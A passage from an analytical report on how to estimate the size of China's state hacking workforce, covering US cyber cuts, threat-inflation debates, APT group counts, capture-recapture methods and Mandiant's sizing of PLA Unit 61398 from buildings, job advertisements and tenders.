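None of these ratios covers the whole Chinese state, because the table leaves out the MSS and its contractors, for whom there is no reliable public count. If they had another 40,000 people, China's total would be 100,000, but the American total would then have to include the NSA and other intelligence agencies too. China could well have a larger lead in people who carry out espionage than in military cyber personnel, but the size of that lead can't be determined from the published figures.

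### Cuts and reorganisation since 2025

The American figures in the table predate the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, shrinking from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400. Press reports that year described plans to cut up to 2,000 civilian posts at the NSA, about 5 to 7 percent of its estimated workforce.

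The CISA cuts do not change the ratios, because the agency's staff defend networks and do not work for the military. The cuts could still help Chinese hackers by leaving fewer people to warn victims and coordinate a response. Ferren and colleagues argue that the United States must restore federal cyber capacity before it can carry out a coherent strategy against Chinese hacking. The NSA cuts would only slightly affect a comparison of signals intelligence staff, since the uncertainty about the agency's size is several times larger than the planned reduction.

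Cyber Command has grown slowly. In April 2026 Rudd told the Senate that its forces met readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". He said the Defense Department did not fully foresee the need for large-scale operations when it designed the Cyber Mission Force. Commanders have an interest in telling Congress that their forces are too small, much as Wray did when he requested money for the FBI. But Rudd's judgement is consistent with GAO's count for the end of 2024, which shows no sign of the growth planned in 2022.

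U.S. Cyber Command's reorganisation, known as CYBERCOM 2.0, focuses on skill. It will create separate bodies for talent management, advanced training and innovation, all of which were still being set up in April 2026. The command's slides describe plans to screen the people the military services send to its teams, standardise incentive pay and control the pace of operations so that staff have time to develop expertise. Rudd said the aim was to "overmatch quantity with quality". Better retention could eventually enlarge the force, but he announced no increase in headcount.

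Rudd reported that the command had realigned forces towards defending the American homeland, which included operations against drug cartels and support for a military mission in Venezuela. It was also working against Russia, Iran and North Korea. The PLA's regional bases likewise have targets across Asia, so neither country can direct its whole force at the other. Moving American teams from China to the cartels would weaken the effort against Beijing without changing any headcount in the table.

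## Why published estimates may be too high or too low

The same estimate can be too high or too low depending on what it is used to measure. The figure of 60,000 PLA cyber personnel is probably several times the number of military operators, yet it leaves out the MSS, the police and the companies that hack for them. Most of the sceptical literature on Chinese hacking dates from the 2010s and is about how dangerous the hacking is, but the incentives it describes also affect claims about size.

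### The sceptics' case

In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*, Lindsay (2015) accepted that China spied aggressively but argued that Americans exaggerated the threat. A shorter version for policymakers, *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, explained that after data is stolen, someone has to find the useful files among petabytes of material and get them through a compartmentalised bureaucracy to people with the skill to use them. China struggled to profit even from foreign data it had obtained legally, especially for advanced products such as fighter aircraft. If that is right, extra operators add little once the analysts and engineers have more stolen data than they can handle.

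Lindsay also thought that China defended itself badly. The Communist Party put political control of information ahead of technical security, which left the country open to criminals and foreign spies. China's military hackers showed little skill or subtlety. Sabotaging physical infrastructure takes careful testing, planning and intelligence, which even experienced American operators found hard, and the PLA's rigid hierarchy made it harder still. China also profited too much from an open internet to want to do serious harm.

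Nick Beecroft of the Carnegie Endowment disputed this kind of reasoning in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (2021). China often steals data or gains access to a network because either may be useful years later, so an assessment made soon after a theft will tend to undervalue it.

*Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) made the more general complaint that American officials, journalists and contractors engage in "threat inflation", a political science term for attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. One of its examples is the number of times outsiders "probe" government computers. A 2008 think-tank commission put the number at hundreds of thousands a day for the Defense Department, while a department official put it at 360 million. The two figures differ by a factor of several hundred,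 and neither measures attacks, because a probe only checks whether there is a way into a network.

The security researcher Jeremy Epstein replied in Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* that defence contractors were indeed chasing cybersecurity money, but that researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived. Epstein compared demanding hard numbers before paying for protection to demanding an accurate count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. This is a good argument for spending on defence under uncertainty, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the number of spies or hackers.

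### How estimates become too high

Officials often publish numbers when they are asking for money, and the agency that estimates the size of a foreign force may benefit from a high figure. Brito and Watkins recount that around 1960 the US Air Force and its Strategic Air Command estimated that Moscow had between 500 and 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. The higher figure gave the Air Force a strong case for taking funds from the Army and Navy. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet Union had fewer than 100, while the United States had 2,000.

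Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, said it took about three weeks to establish that the missile gap was in America's favour. A dispute about the size of China's hacking forces would take much longer to settle, because a hacker at a desk looks much like any other programmer. GAO needed almost two years to count the Defense Department's own cyber staff, even with the department's help.

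The fifty-to-one claim also came from a budget hearing, where an official with two defensible estimates has a reason to give Congress the larger one. An agency with a low estimate has little reason to volunteer it. Published figures will therefore tend to come from the upper end of what agencies believe, even if nobody makes anything up. The setting does not make the claim wrong, since officials who face a real threat also need money.

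Security firms also have an interest in exaggerating the threat. According to Scientific American's *New Book Cuts Through Fog of Hype Cloaking Cyberwar*, the number of firms lobbying Congress on cybersecurity rose from 4 in 2001 to 1,489 in 2012. A real increase in hacking would also have attracted more lobbyists, so the rise is weak evidence of exaggeration. Better evidence comes from Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, whose *The ethics and perils of APT research* (2015) described start-ups and established firms alike "fighting for the headlines" that come with state-sponsored attacks. Security firms seldom publish headcounts of hackers, but their reports supply much of the public evidence behind other people's estimates.

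Classification makes errors hard to correct. In a case described by Brito and Watkins, a CIA official said publicly that cyberattacks had caused power cuts abroad, and a bestselling book and a television programme then blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil. The utility, the grid operator and the Brazilian regulator each investigated and found that soot and dust on the insulators had caused the blackout. Nobody outside government can investigate a classified headcount this way, so a wrong figure can circulate for years.

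Repetition makes one source look like several. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous intelligence officials, that Chinese and Russian hackers had penetrated the American power grid. That July the chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee cited the article at a hearing. A reader who found the claim in both places might think Congress had confirmed it, though the only evidence was still the officials' anonymous statements. The figure of 60,000 PLA personnel spread in much the same way.

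Press coverage is also one-sided. In *Evaluating China's Road to Cyber Super Power*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, Williams (2021) observes that the free press in the United States publishes leaks and breaches. Anyone who read all those stories could conclude that China is far stronger than a defenseless United States. The Chinese press is not free to report American break-ins in the same way, so the number of known Chinese attacks is a poor guide to which country has the larger force.

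### How estimates become too low

Secrecy can also push estimates down, because outsiders count only the units, companies and intrusions they can find. DeSombre told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2022 that China's capabilities probably exceeded what open sources revealed.

Estimates based on known intrusions leave out teams that have never been detected. According to Shah's CSIS commentary, Chinese hackers have become harder to detect because they enter through routers and firewalls, use the victim's own software instead of malware, and hide their traffic in networks of hijacked devices. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that Microsoft and American agencies exposed in May 2023, used these methods. In February 2024 CISA and its partner agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years, so a count of known Chinese groups in 2021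 would have missed it.

The teams that get caught are not typical. DeSombre found that many Chinese operations were easy to detect because Beijing no longer minded being blamed and saw little point in paying for stealth. Some groups were still using tools that the industry had linked to the PLA since 2013. Investigators will catch such groups repeatedly but may never find a more careful team.

Commercial incentives can also lead security firms to leave out some attacks entirely, as well as to exaggerate those they publicise. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. It found that the firms wrote little about attacks on activists, exiles and other civil society groups, which can't afford their services. China's security services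 put a lot of effort into watching dissidents and minorities, so estimates based on the firms' reports may be too low. It was a university group, Citizen Lab, that traced a hack of the Tibetan exile government to a Chinese campaign across 103 countries.

No single firm sees most hacking activity. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026) used a language model to extract data from 13,308 threat reports and found that any two publishers typically had very little overlap in the hackers they tracked. About 96 percent of the reports were in English. Comparatively few reports covered attacks on Mongolia, Laos or Cambodia, though nearly all the attacks they described were espionage.

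Low overlap between security firms' lists of campaigns suggests that many campaigns are missing from every list. Suppose two firms each detect 100 campaigns and only 20 are on both lists. The first firm has found a fifth of the second firm's campaigns. If it has also found a fifth of all campaigns, there are 500 in total, although the two lists together contain only 180. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. The figure of 500 would probably be too high, because firms specialise in different regions and customers, which reduces the overlap, but the true total would still be more than 180.

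Military counts exclude contractors by definition. Williams notes that the MSS hired hackers as contractors to make up for a shortage of talent. Contracting may therefore grow fastest when the state cannot fill its own posts, and an analyst who tracked only official staff would see no growth.

Some organizations also have reasons to understate the problem. A company that discloses a breach may lose customers, and in 2022 DeSombre was still urging Congress to make notification mandatory. Intelligence agencies may keep quiet about a Chinese unit to avoid revealing how they found it. These motives affect the evidence about intrusions and units, whereas budget motives mostly affect the totals that officials announce, so there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

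### What Beijing believes and what it says

In 2020 the Pentagon reported that China "believes its cyber capabilities and cyber personnel lag behind the United States", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber power is neck-and-neck with US, Harvard research finds*. In November 2022 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission said the PLA had a tenfold advantage in personnel.

The two claims conflict only if "lag" refers to numbers. The Pentagon added that China was trying to improve training and encourage innovation at home, which suggests that the concern was mainly about quality. According to DeSombre, Chinese officials estimated that the country was short of 1.4 million cybersecurity workers, but that figure covers the whole economy, including banks and factories that need people to protect their networks. The hacking forces could therefore be large even if the country has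 too few people defending its networks.

The Pentagon's sentence is also a second-hand, American account of what China believes. Chinese institutions compete for money too, so a PLA department that wanted a bigger budget would have a reason to tell its leaders that the Americans were ahead. If the Pentagon relied on internal Chinese documents, it may have repeated Chinese exaggerations of the American threat.

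Beijing publicly denies the accusations and makes its own. Lindsay recounts that after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance programmes in 2013, the People's Daily compared the United States to a thief crying "stop thief". When Washington and its allies blamed the MSS for the Microsoft Exchange intrusions in 2021, the Shanghai scholar Lu Chuanying objected that they had offered no evidence. The Chinese companies Antiy and Qihoo 360 have published analyses of NSA and CIA hacking. DeSombre thought these claims credible because both firms protect many Chinese computers, but wrote that the reports relied heavily on leaked American files and contained too little that outsiders could check.

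Chinese officials have also adopted the sceptics' argument. In April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a report claiming that American agencies had blamed China for the Volt Typhoon intrusions in order to win larger budgets from Congress. The agencies do benefit from such warnings, but that isn't evidence that someone else carried out the intrusions.

None of these responses helps much in estimating the size of China's hacking forces. Beijing would deny the intrusions whether it employed 10,000 hackers or 200,000, and American hacking of China, however extensive, does not change the number of Chinese hackers. The government could refute an inflated headcount by publishing a real one, but it may not want to. Williams suggests exaggerated headlines may delight Beijing, presumably because a fearsome reputation is useful.

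### The sceptics' predictions after 2023

The intrusions disclosed since 2023 count most against Lindsay's low opinion of China's military hackers. Shah attributes Volt Typhoon to the military and describes how it got into American military installations overseas. Chinese hackers have also penetrated energy, transport and water systems in the United States. The Dutch military intelligence service now considers China equal to the United States in offensive operations, which also counts against Lindsay's view that the American advantage was growing.

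The argument about absorbing stolen data has held up in part. The Salt Typhoon intruders picked out individual politicians from a vast quantity of telecommunications data, so China can now exploit at least some of what it steals on that scale. Shah thinks they may have used large language models. But finding one person's records is much easier than building a jet engine from stolen designs, and the telecoms intrusions don't show whether China can do that. As for the claim that China's defences are weak, DeSombre already considered them robust in 2022 and thought they could detect many American operations.

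Brito and Watkins dismissed as speculation the claim that China had planted "logic bombs", programs that can cause damage on command, throughout American infrastructure. They were right that nobody had published evidence for it. But requiring evidence, though a good way to test a claim, is a poor way to predict what a secret service will do. Volt Typhoon later showed that the underlying fear was reasonable, although investigators described hidden access rather than pre-installed bombs.

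Sceptics have been most accurate in doubting predictions of catastrophe. Lawson (2020), in *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, found that no attack had come close to the disasters Americans had feared for more than two decades. Neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon caused one. Official language has also become more measured. Lin (2026) quotes the 2026 US threat assessment, which predicts that Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport if America intervened in a war over Taiwan. Lindsay's argument that China has too much to lose applies mainly in peacetime. Pu (2015), in *Article Review 38*, recognised this weakness early and warned that the cyber threat would grow if relations between the two countries deteriorated.

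These results are better evidence of skill and intent than of numbers. A few dozen people or several hundred could have carried out the Volt Typhoon campaign, so its success does not show whether the total headcount is large or small. The sceptics underestimated what Chinese hackers could do, but their objections to unsupported totals remain valid.

### Tests for a new figure

A reader who comes across a new estimate can ask:

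- Whom does it count? If the source switches between "hackers", "operators" and "personnel", the number probably belongs to the widest group.
- Where did it first appear? Ten articles that lead back to one anonymous official are one piece of evidence. The original may also include a range or an "up to" that later writers dropped.
- What did somebody actually observe? It might be staff lists, buildings, job advertisements or intrusions. The source should explain how it turned these into a number of people, so that others can redo the calculation.
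- What would prove it wrong? Phrases such as "at least" and "as many as" make a figure very hard to disprove.
- Would the same people have published a figure half as large? If not, similar estimates that came out lower may have stayed in a drawer.
- What could the method not detect? A count of soldiers misses contractors, and a count of intrusions misses quiet teams. If the missing part could be larger than the total, the figure is only a minimum.
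- Which year does it describe? China reorganised its military hackers around 2016 and again in 2024, so a recent report may contain a number for an organisation that no longer exists.

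## Counting tracked hacking groups

Many security firms publish lists of hacking groups rather than headcounts. A tracked group, often called an advanced persistent threat or APT, is a named set of intrusions that a firm or government attributes to one actor. These lists are based on break-ins that investigators have examined, so their evidence is firmer than that behind most official headcounts. But recent counts of Chinese groups range from about 44 to 210, and no reliable method exists for converting any of them into a number of people.

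### From traces to a name

Investigators begin with what the intruders left in a victim's network, such as malware and the addresses of the servers that controlled it. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security firm FireEye, lists other clues, including language settings in the malware, the hours the hackers kept and the kinds of data they looked for. Hackers can plant false clues, but FireEye thought they would usually make a mistake that exposed the trick.

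Analysts then compare the intrusion with earlier ones. If it matches none of them, they open a new cluster under a temporary label. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a four-digit number, and Google uses "UNC", for "uncategorised", and a number. Once a firm knows enough about a cluster, it chooses a permanent name. Microsoft's names for Chinese groups end in "Typhoon", and CrowdStrike's end in "Panda" (CrowdStrike, *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary*, 2026). Google continues the APT numbers of Mandiant, which it bought in 2022. Analysts may later merge two groups after finding links between them, which FireEye said happened frequently.

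The number of groups that analysts find in the same evidence depends on how much similarity they require. Suppose intrusions A and B used the same server, while A and C used the same malware. Analysts who accept either link will count one group. Those who accept only shared servers will count two, because C used a different server, and those who require both links will count three.

### One team with several names, and several teams with one

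Each firm sees mainly its own customers' networks, so several firms may find parts of the same team's work and name them separately. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a public database of hacking groups and methods, lists six other names for Volt Typhoon, including CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced a project to match their names. They had already matched more than 80 adversaries by then, according to ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?*, but did not adopt a common naming standard.

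Even a single list can count a team twice. MITRE lists LuminousMoth both as its own group and as an alias of Mustang Panda, and Thrip both as its own group and as an alias of Lotus Blossom. Some analysts think APT19 and Deep Panda are one group, but MITRE says public sources cannot settle the question. Investigators can also mistake one team for two when it changes its tools. FireEye described a group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014. The group kept using some of the old ones, but if it had replaced them all, investigators might have taken it for a new group.

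The opposite mistake is to put several teams under one name, and shared malware makes this more likely. Several Chinese groups use ShadowPad, a backdoor program that lets hackers return to a computer. An analyst who treated it as one team's signature would count them all as one group. According to MITRE, Earth Lusca also uses malware common to APT41 and other Chinese groups, but researchers consider it separate because its methods and servers are different.

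Relay networks, which are made up of hijacked or rented devices that hide where an attack comes from, make the evidence from servers less reliable too. Malachiński's *The hidden network*, a study for the French security firm Orange Cyberdefense, describes how several Chinese groups used one such network, Raptor Train, which a publicly traded Chinese company helped to manage. Analysts can mistake two teams for one if they attack through the same device, or count one team several times if it keeps switching devices.

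Some groups share victims. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* describes a "Premier Pass-as-a-Service" model involving Earth Estries and Earth Naga, in which one group gives another access to a network it has already entered. Investigators would then find two sets of tools in one intrusion and have to decide whether both belonged to the same team.

### Current counts

The highest recent count comes from Forescout's *2025 Threat Roundup*, which associated 210 groups with China, 112 with Russia and 55 with Iran. MITRE's list from February 2026 describes about 44 groups as Chinese or probably Chinese. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gave a total of 182 groups for all countries in October.

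CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) counts 281 groups, but that total covers every country and includes criminals and hacktivists. Names in other lists provide a minimum for the number of Chinese groups the firm tracks. MITRE's list and Malachiński's study together contain 24 different Panda names and 18 APT numbers for Chinese groups. MITRE's list also contains 13 Typhoon names.

| Tracker | Date | Chinese groups | What the number covers |
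|---|---|---|---|
| Forescout | 2025 | 210 | Groups "associated with" China |
| MITRE | February 2026 | About 44 | Entries described as Chinese |
| CrowdStrike | By February 2026 | At least 24 | Panda names in other lists |
| Google | By February 2026 | At least 18 | APT numbers in other lists |
| Microsoft | By February 2026 | At least 13 | Typhoon names in MITRE's list |

The last three rows are minimums, so they don't show which firm tracks the most groups. Google's count would be far higher if it included temporary clusters. One alias of Mustang Panda is UNC6384, so if Google assigns these numbers in order, it has opened more than 6,000 clusters worldwide. Most of them are probably not Chinese, and many may be fragments of groups that already have names.

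Different sources could explain some of the gap between MITRE's and Forescout's counts. MITRE uses only public reporting, while a security firm can add groups it has found itself. MITRE's total also depends on how one reads its entries. The description of APT18 never mentions China, but one of its aliases, Dynamite Panda, suggests a Chinese link. The 44 groups include Cinnamon Tempest, a ransomware group that may or may not be spying for the state.

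These lists also don't reliably show how many groups are active now. A firm's total will keep rising if it adds new groups without removing old ones. CrowdStrike named 24 new adversaries in 2025. MITRE still lists APT1, which Mandiant linked to the PLA's Unit 61398 in 2013, although the military department that controlled the unit no longer exists.

### The fall in activity after 2014

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. FireEye then examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The number of active break-ins each month began to fall in mid-2014.

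Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that this spying had fallen by 90 percent in two years, and that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping to the agreement. FireEye did not dispute that, but it did not see the agreement as the turning point, because the fall had begun more than a year earlier. It attributed the fall to several causes, including Xi's efforts to centralise control of hacking and stop officials from using state resources for themselves, public exposure of Chinese operations, and American pressure.

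The timing of the fall fits American pressure best. The United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking in May 2014, just before the fall began. The PLA's reorganisation came at the end of 2015, too late to have started it. The agreement may still have helped keep activity low afterwards.

Some of the fall may also reflect limits in FireEye's data, which came from its own investigations and its customers' networks. FireEye acknowledged that its coverage varied by region. One group stopped attacking organisations in the United States but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. A firm with mostly American customers could easily record this as a decline. Malachiński also writes that the MSS took on a larger role after researchers exposed the PLA's operations, and used contractors for more covert work. If so, hackers who were harder to detect may have replaced some of those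 FireEye had been tracking.

None of these explanations requires China to have employed fewer hackers. From September 2015 to June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the 72 groups it tracked break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some of the other 59 were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region, so their absence from this count doesn't mean they had disbanded.

CrowdStrike reported 38 percent more China-linked intrusions in 2025, after a 150 percent increase in 2024. Together these would mean about three and a half times as many intrusions in 2025 as in 2023, and China's hacking workforce is very unlikely to have grown that fast. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, reported that its investigations of Chinese activity grew by nearly 75 percent in 2025, about twice CrowdStrike's rate. The two firms have different customers and count different things.

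### Zero-days attributed to China

Another way to measure activity is to count the zero-days that Chinese groups use. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), attributed at least 10 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2025, double the number for 2024 but below the 12 for 2023. China used more than any other state, as it had for nearly a decade.

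| Year | Zero-days Google tracked | Attributed to Chinese espionage groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 12 |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | At least 10 |

Zero-day counts this small can change a lot without any change in the hacking force behind them. Hackers sometimes chain three or more flaws together to get into one device, so a single operation can add three to the total. North Korea's count fell from five in 2024 to none in 2025, but that doesn't imply that it cut its hacking force.

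The Chinese figures are probably too low as well. They include only flaws that somebody discovered, disclosed and attributed. The routers, firewalls and similar devices that Chinese groups prefer to attack usually can't run the software that detects intruders. Charrier and colleagues therefore think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices, which covers all attackers, is too low.

Zero-days are also a poor way to tell groups apart. Charrier and colleagues found signs that Chinese groups increasingly share exploits. If one team of researchers supplied a flaw to ten groups, the number of zero-days would rise by one, but a firm could add ten groups to its list. The number of zero-days reflects the skill of a few specialists more than the size of the workforce.

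### Estimating the groups nobody has found

Analysts can apply capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate fish populations, to hacking groups as well as campaigns. The groups that appear on both firms' lists correspond to the marked fish that turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one firm tracks 60 Chinese groups, another tracks 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second firm has found half of the first firm's groups, so its 50 imply a total of about 100. In general:

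*estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ groups on both lists*

Here the estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 groups. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different groups, which leaves 20 that neither firm has found.

The calculation works only if the firms find groups independently, meaning that a group on one list is no more or less likely than any other group to be on the other. But when one firm publishes the details of a group's malware, its rivals search their own customers' networks for it. This increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low. Regional specialisation has the opposite effect.

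The table shows how much this matters when the lists still have 60 and 50 groups. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Recorded overlap | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms find groups independently | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Firms follow up each other's reports | 40 | 75 | 100 |
| Firms specialise in different regions | 15 | 200 | 100 |
| Firms fail to match 10 shared groups | 20 | 150 | 100 |
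| Another 100 groups are too quiet for either firm to detect | 30 | 100 | 200 |

Matching hacking groups is harder than recognizing a marked fish, because analysts often disagree about whether two names refer to the same team. The 80 adversaries that Microsoft and CrowdStrike had matched by June 2025 would be a poor measure of the overlap between their lists, because they include only the matches completed by then and are not limited to China.

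With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between firms. But extra lists don't help count groups too quiet for any firm to detect, which may include some of China's best.

### From groups to people

Even a perfect list of groups would not give the number of hackers, because groups have no standard size. Malachiński's study comes with an interactive map of the organisations behind Chinese hacking, which he and his colleagues built from public sources up to October 2024. It has more than 300 entries, including 42 state bodies, 171 private companies, 19 front companies and 24 universities. More than 400 links connect them, each with a confidence rating. Only 20 names of hacking groups appear on the map, as tags on these organisations.

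Those 20 names refer to very different things. APT1 was a bureau of the PLA's signals intelligence department. APT40 belongs to the MSS's provincial department in Hainan, which hid behind front companies. The map's researchers linked 13 such companies to it, many with similar names and the same addresses or registrants. Treating each company as a separate contractor would count one operation 13 times. APT10 included people who worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the MSS bureau there.

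The map also contains many organisations that no group name covers. A company that supplies software flaws or manages a relay network may support several groups without breaking into anything itself, and a count of groups would miss its staff. Adding them to each group they supported would count the same people several times. FireEye also doubted that the state directed or supported all 72 of its groups to the same degree, so some may have included patriotic volunteers or criminals.

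To estimate a headcount from the number of groups, an analyst would have to assume an average group size. MITRE's 44 groups with ten people each would total 440, while Forescout's 210 groups with 500 people each would total 105,000, more than two hundred times as many. The analyst could not choose between these averages from group counts alone, and would need staff figures for the units and companies behind the names.

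## Sizing units from buildings, job advertisements and tenders

The best-known estimate of a single Chinese hacking unit's staff is in Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). Mandiant had traced break-ins by the group it called APT1 back to 2006 and identified the group as Unit 61398, the Second Bureau of the PLA's Third Department. It then searched for public evidence of the unit in Shanghai and found a large building, recruitment notices and an order for fibre-optic cable. It estimated that the unit had "hundreds, and perhaps thousands" of people.

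### The building on Datong Road

Mandiant's estimate of the size of Unit 61398 comes mainly from the size of its premises. Public records showed that a construction company had finished a "Center Building" for the unit in early 2007, at 208 Datong Road in Shanghai's Pudong district. The building has 12 storeys and 130,663 square feet, and Mandiant thought it held offices for about 2,000 people. That is about 65 square feet (6 square metres) per person, which is very little if the total includes corridors, stairs and lifts.

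Other assumptions about floor space give very different results. At 100 square feet per person, the building would still be crowded, while 250 would leave room for servers, classrooms and meeting rooms.

| Space per person | People in the Center Building | People in three buildings of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 65 sq ft (implied by Mandiant's figures) | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 sq ft | 1,300 | 3,900 |
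| 250 sq ft | 520 | 1,600 |

The last column is hypothetical. Mandiant wrote that the unit had several buildings, some even larger, but did not give their floor areas.

If one building held 2,000 people, the unit could not have had only hundreds. Mandiant was still right to publish a range that included hundreds, because an outsider can't see how many of the 12 floors are offices. The unit also had a logistics section, an outpatient clinic, a kindergarten and guesthouses, whose staff count toward the total only under the broadest definition of the force.

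A rough top-down estimate gives a higher figure. Mandiant repeated an estimate of 130,000 people for the entire Third Department, which had 12 bureaus, three research institutes and 16 regional and functional bureaus. That averages about 4,200 people for each of the 31 bodies. But the 130,000 figure is no better documented than the other totals for the department, and outsiders don't know whether the Second Bureau was of average size.

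The cable order came from an internal China Telecom memo that Mandiant found online. The unit wanted to run military fibre through six of the company's ports and offered at most 40,000 yuan for each. The memo was valuable for identifying the unit because it gave the cover number and real name together, but it is almost no help in estimating the unit's size, since a connection costing up to 240,000 yuan could serve fifty people or several thousand.

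### Staff and victims

Mandiant found 141 organisations that the group had broken into over about seven years, 115 of them in the United States. That would be one known victim for every 14 staff if the unit had 2,000 people, or one for every four if it had 520.

The number of victims at any one time is a better guide to the workload. In the 91 cases where Mandiant could tell, the group kept its access for an average of 356 days. If that average holds for all 141 victims, the hackers had access to about 20 known victims at a time. A staff of 2,000 would then mean 100 people per victim, which seems far too many even with translators and analysts included. But Mandiant believed it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity. If it had found a tenth of the victims, there would have been ten people per victim, which is plausible. The victim count therefore can't confirm or refute the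 estimate from the building.

Mandiant separately estimated the number of operators from the group's servers, which probably numbered more than 1,000. It concluded that running them would take "at least dozens, but potentially hundreds" of operators, plus linguists, malware authors, industry experts and IT staff. Both estimates would fit a unit of 300 people with 200 operators, or one of 3,000 with 50. Logins don't narrow this down. Mandiant recorded 1,905 in two years, fewer than three a day. They came from 832 internet addresses, but one person can use many addresses.

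All these comparisons depend on the group and the unit being the same. One alternative, which Mandiant acknowledged but considered unlikely, was that a secret organisation with similar resources was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

### Job advertisements

Recruitment notices are better evidence of what a unit does than of how big it is. Mandiant found that Unit 61398 recruited at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Zhejiang University. It wanted people with training in fields such as circuits and communications engineering, and often required good English. The English requirement fits the unit's targets, since 87 percent of its victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language. The notices that Mandiant reproduced list subjects and tests, but not the number of openings.

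Mandiant's examples may have been offers to sponsor students who would join the unit years later, if at all, rather than ordinary job advertisements. Their codes for politics, English and mathematics match those of China's national entrance examination for postgraduate study.

When a notice does give a number of openings, an analyst can estimate the size of a stable unit with a simple formula:

*staff = people hired per year × average years of service*

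A unit of stable size that hires 50 people a year has 200 people if they stay for four years on average, and 600 if they stay for twelve. The same 50 openings could also come from a small unit that is growing quickly. Outsiders who see only the advertisements can't tell replacements from new posts, and seldom know how long people stay.

Counting advertisements can also misstate the number of hires. A unit that fails to fill a post may advertise it again the next year, so the post is counted twice. Front companies like those in Hainan can advertise the same job under different names. Posts filled by transfers from other units or by graduates of the PLA's own academies may never be advertised publicly. The first two problems raise the total and the third lowers it, so a total based on advertisements is neither a maximum nor a minimum.

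### What a tender contains

A tender invites companies to bid for a contract, and an award notice names the winner. PLA units and police bureaus publish many of both. The documents typically include the buyer's name or cover number, a contact person, a delivery address, specifications, quantities and sometimes a price. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products and found them "strikingly explicit" about sensitive cyber and space capabilities. They think the PLA was trying to attract commercial companies that had not worked with it before.

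PLA Unit 61419, based in Qingdao, used to monitor Japanese and Korean communications for the Third Department. *China's PLA Unit 61419 Purchasing Foreign Antivirus Products, Likely for Exploitation*, by the security firm Recorded Future, describes six procurement documents from 2019 in which the unit sought 14 security products from companies including Kaspersky, McAfee and Trend Micro. The unit was probably not protecting its own computers, because it wanted the English versions and the Chinese government had excluded Kaspersky and Symantec from its approved suppliers in 2014. Recorded Future thought it more likely that hackers would test whether the products detected new malware, or take them apart to find zero-days.

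Both uses are plausible, but the evidence for an actual attack is weak. Japanese police linked the unit to Tick, a hacking group that exploited two zero-days in Trend Micro products in the summer of 2019. The unit's request for Trend Micro software came months later and was for a different product, so that purchase can't explain the attack. Recorded Future also considered Tick's link to the unit hard to confirm.

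The quantities suggest a test laboratory and are a poor guide to the unit's total staff. Each product was for 10 to 30 terminals. The quantities add up to 210, but one computer could run several products in turn, so the laboratory may have had only 30 machines. A notice of a planned power cut, which helped Recorded Future to locate the unit, is also easy to misread. It mentions the unit's logistics department and 231 "district customers", without making clear how many of those customers were connected to the unit.

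The addresses were more useful. All six documents gave the same contact, a Mr Yu, and the same street address, which belongs to a hotel with a walled compound behind it. Another unit, 61650, also used that address, so Recorded Future thought it was probably a subordinate office. Court records from a lease dispute show that in 2014 Unit 61419 had let a building in Shanghai to a hotel company, so an analyst who estimated staff from the floor space of all the unit's property would have overestimated its size.

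Tenders also record what a unit wants to buy, which may differ from what it gets. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies asked for specific models of advanced chips and computing equipment 540 times between 2019 and 2025, but the records do not show whether restricted goods arrived. WireScreen, the data company behind those figures, found failed tenders and shell companies among the records. If a buyer repeats a failed tender, the same need can be counted twice.

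Important items can be hidden in unrelated contracts. In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing, now part of the Cyberspace Force, awarded a 2.56 million yuan contract for construction work that also included four Nvidia workstations. A search limited to computer purchases could easily miss this contract.

### Cyber ranges

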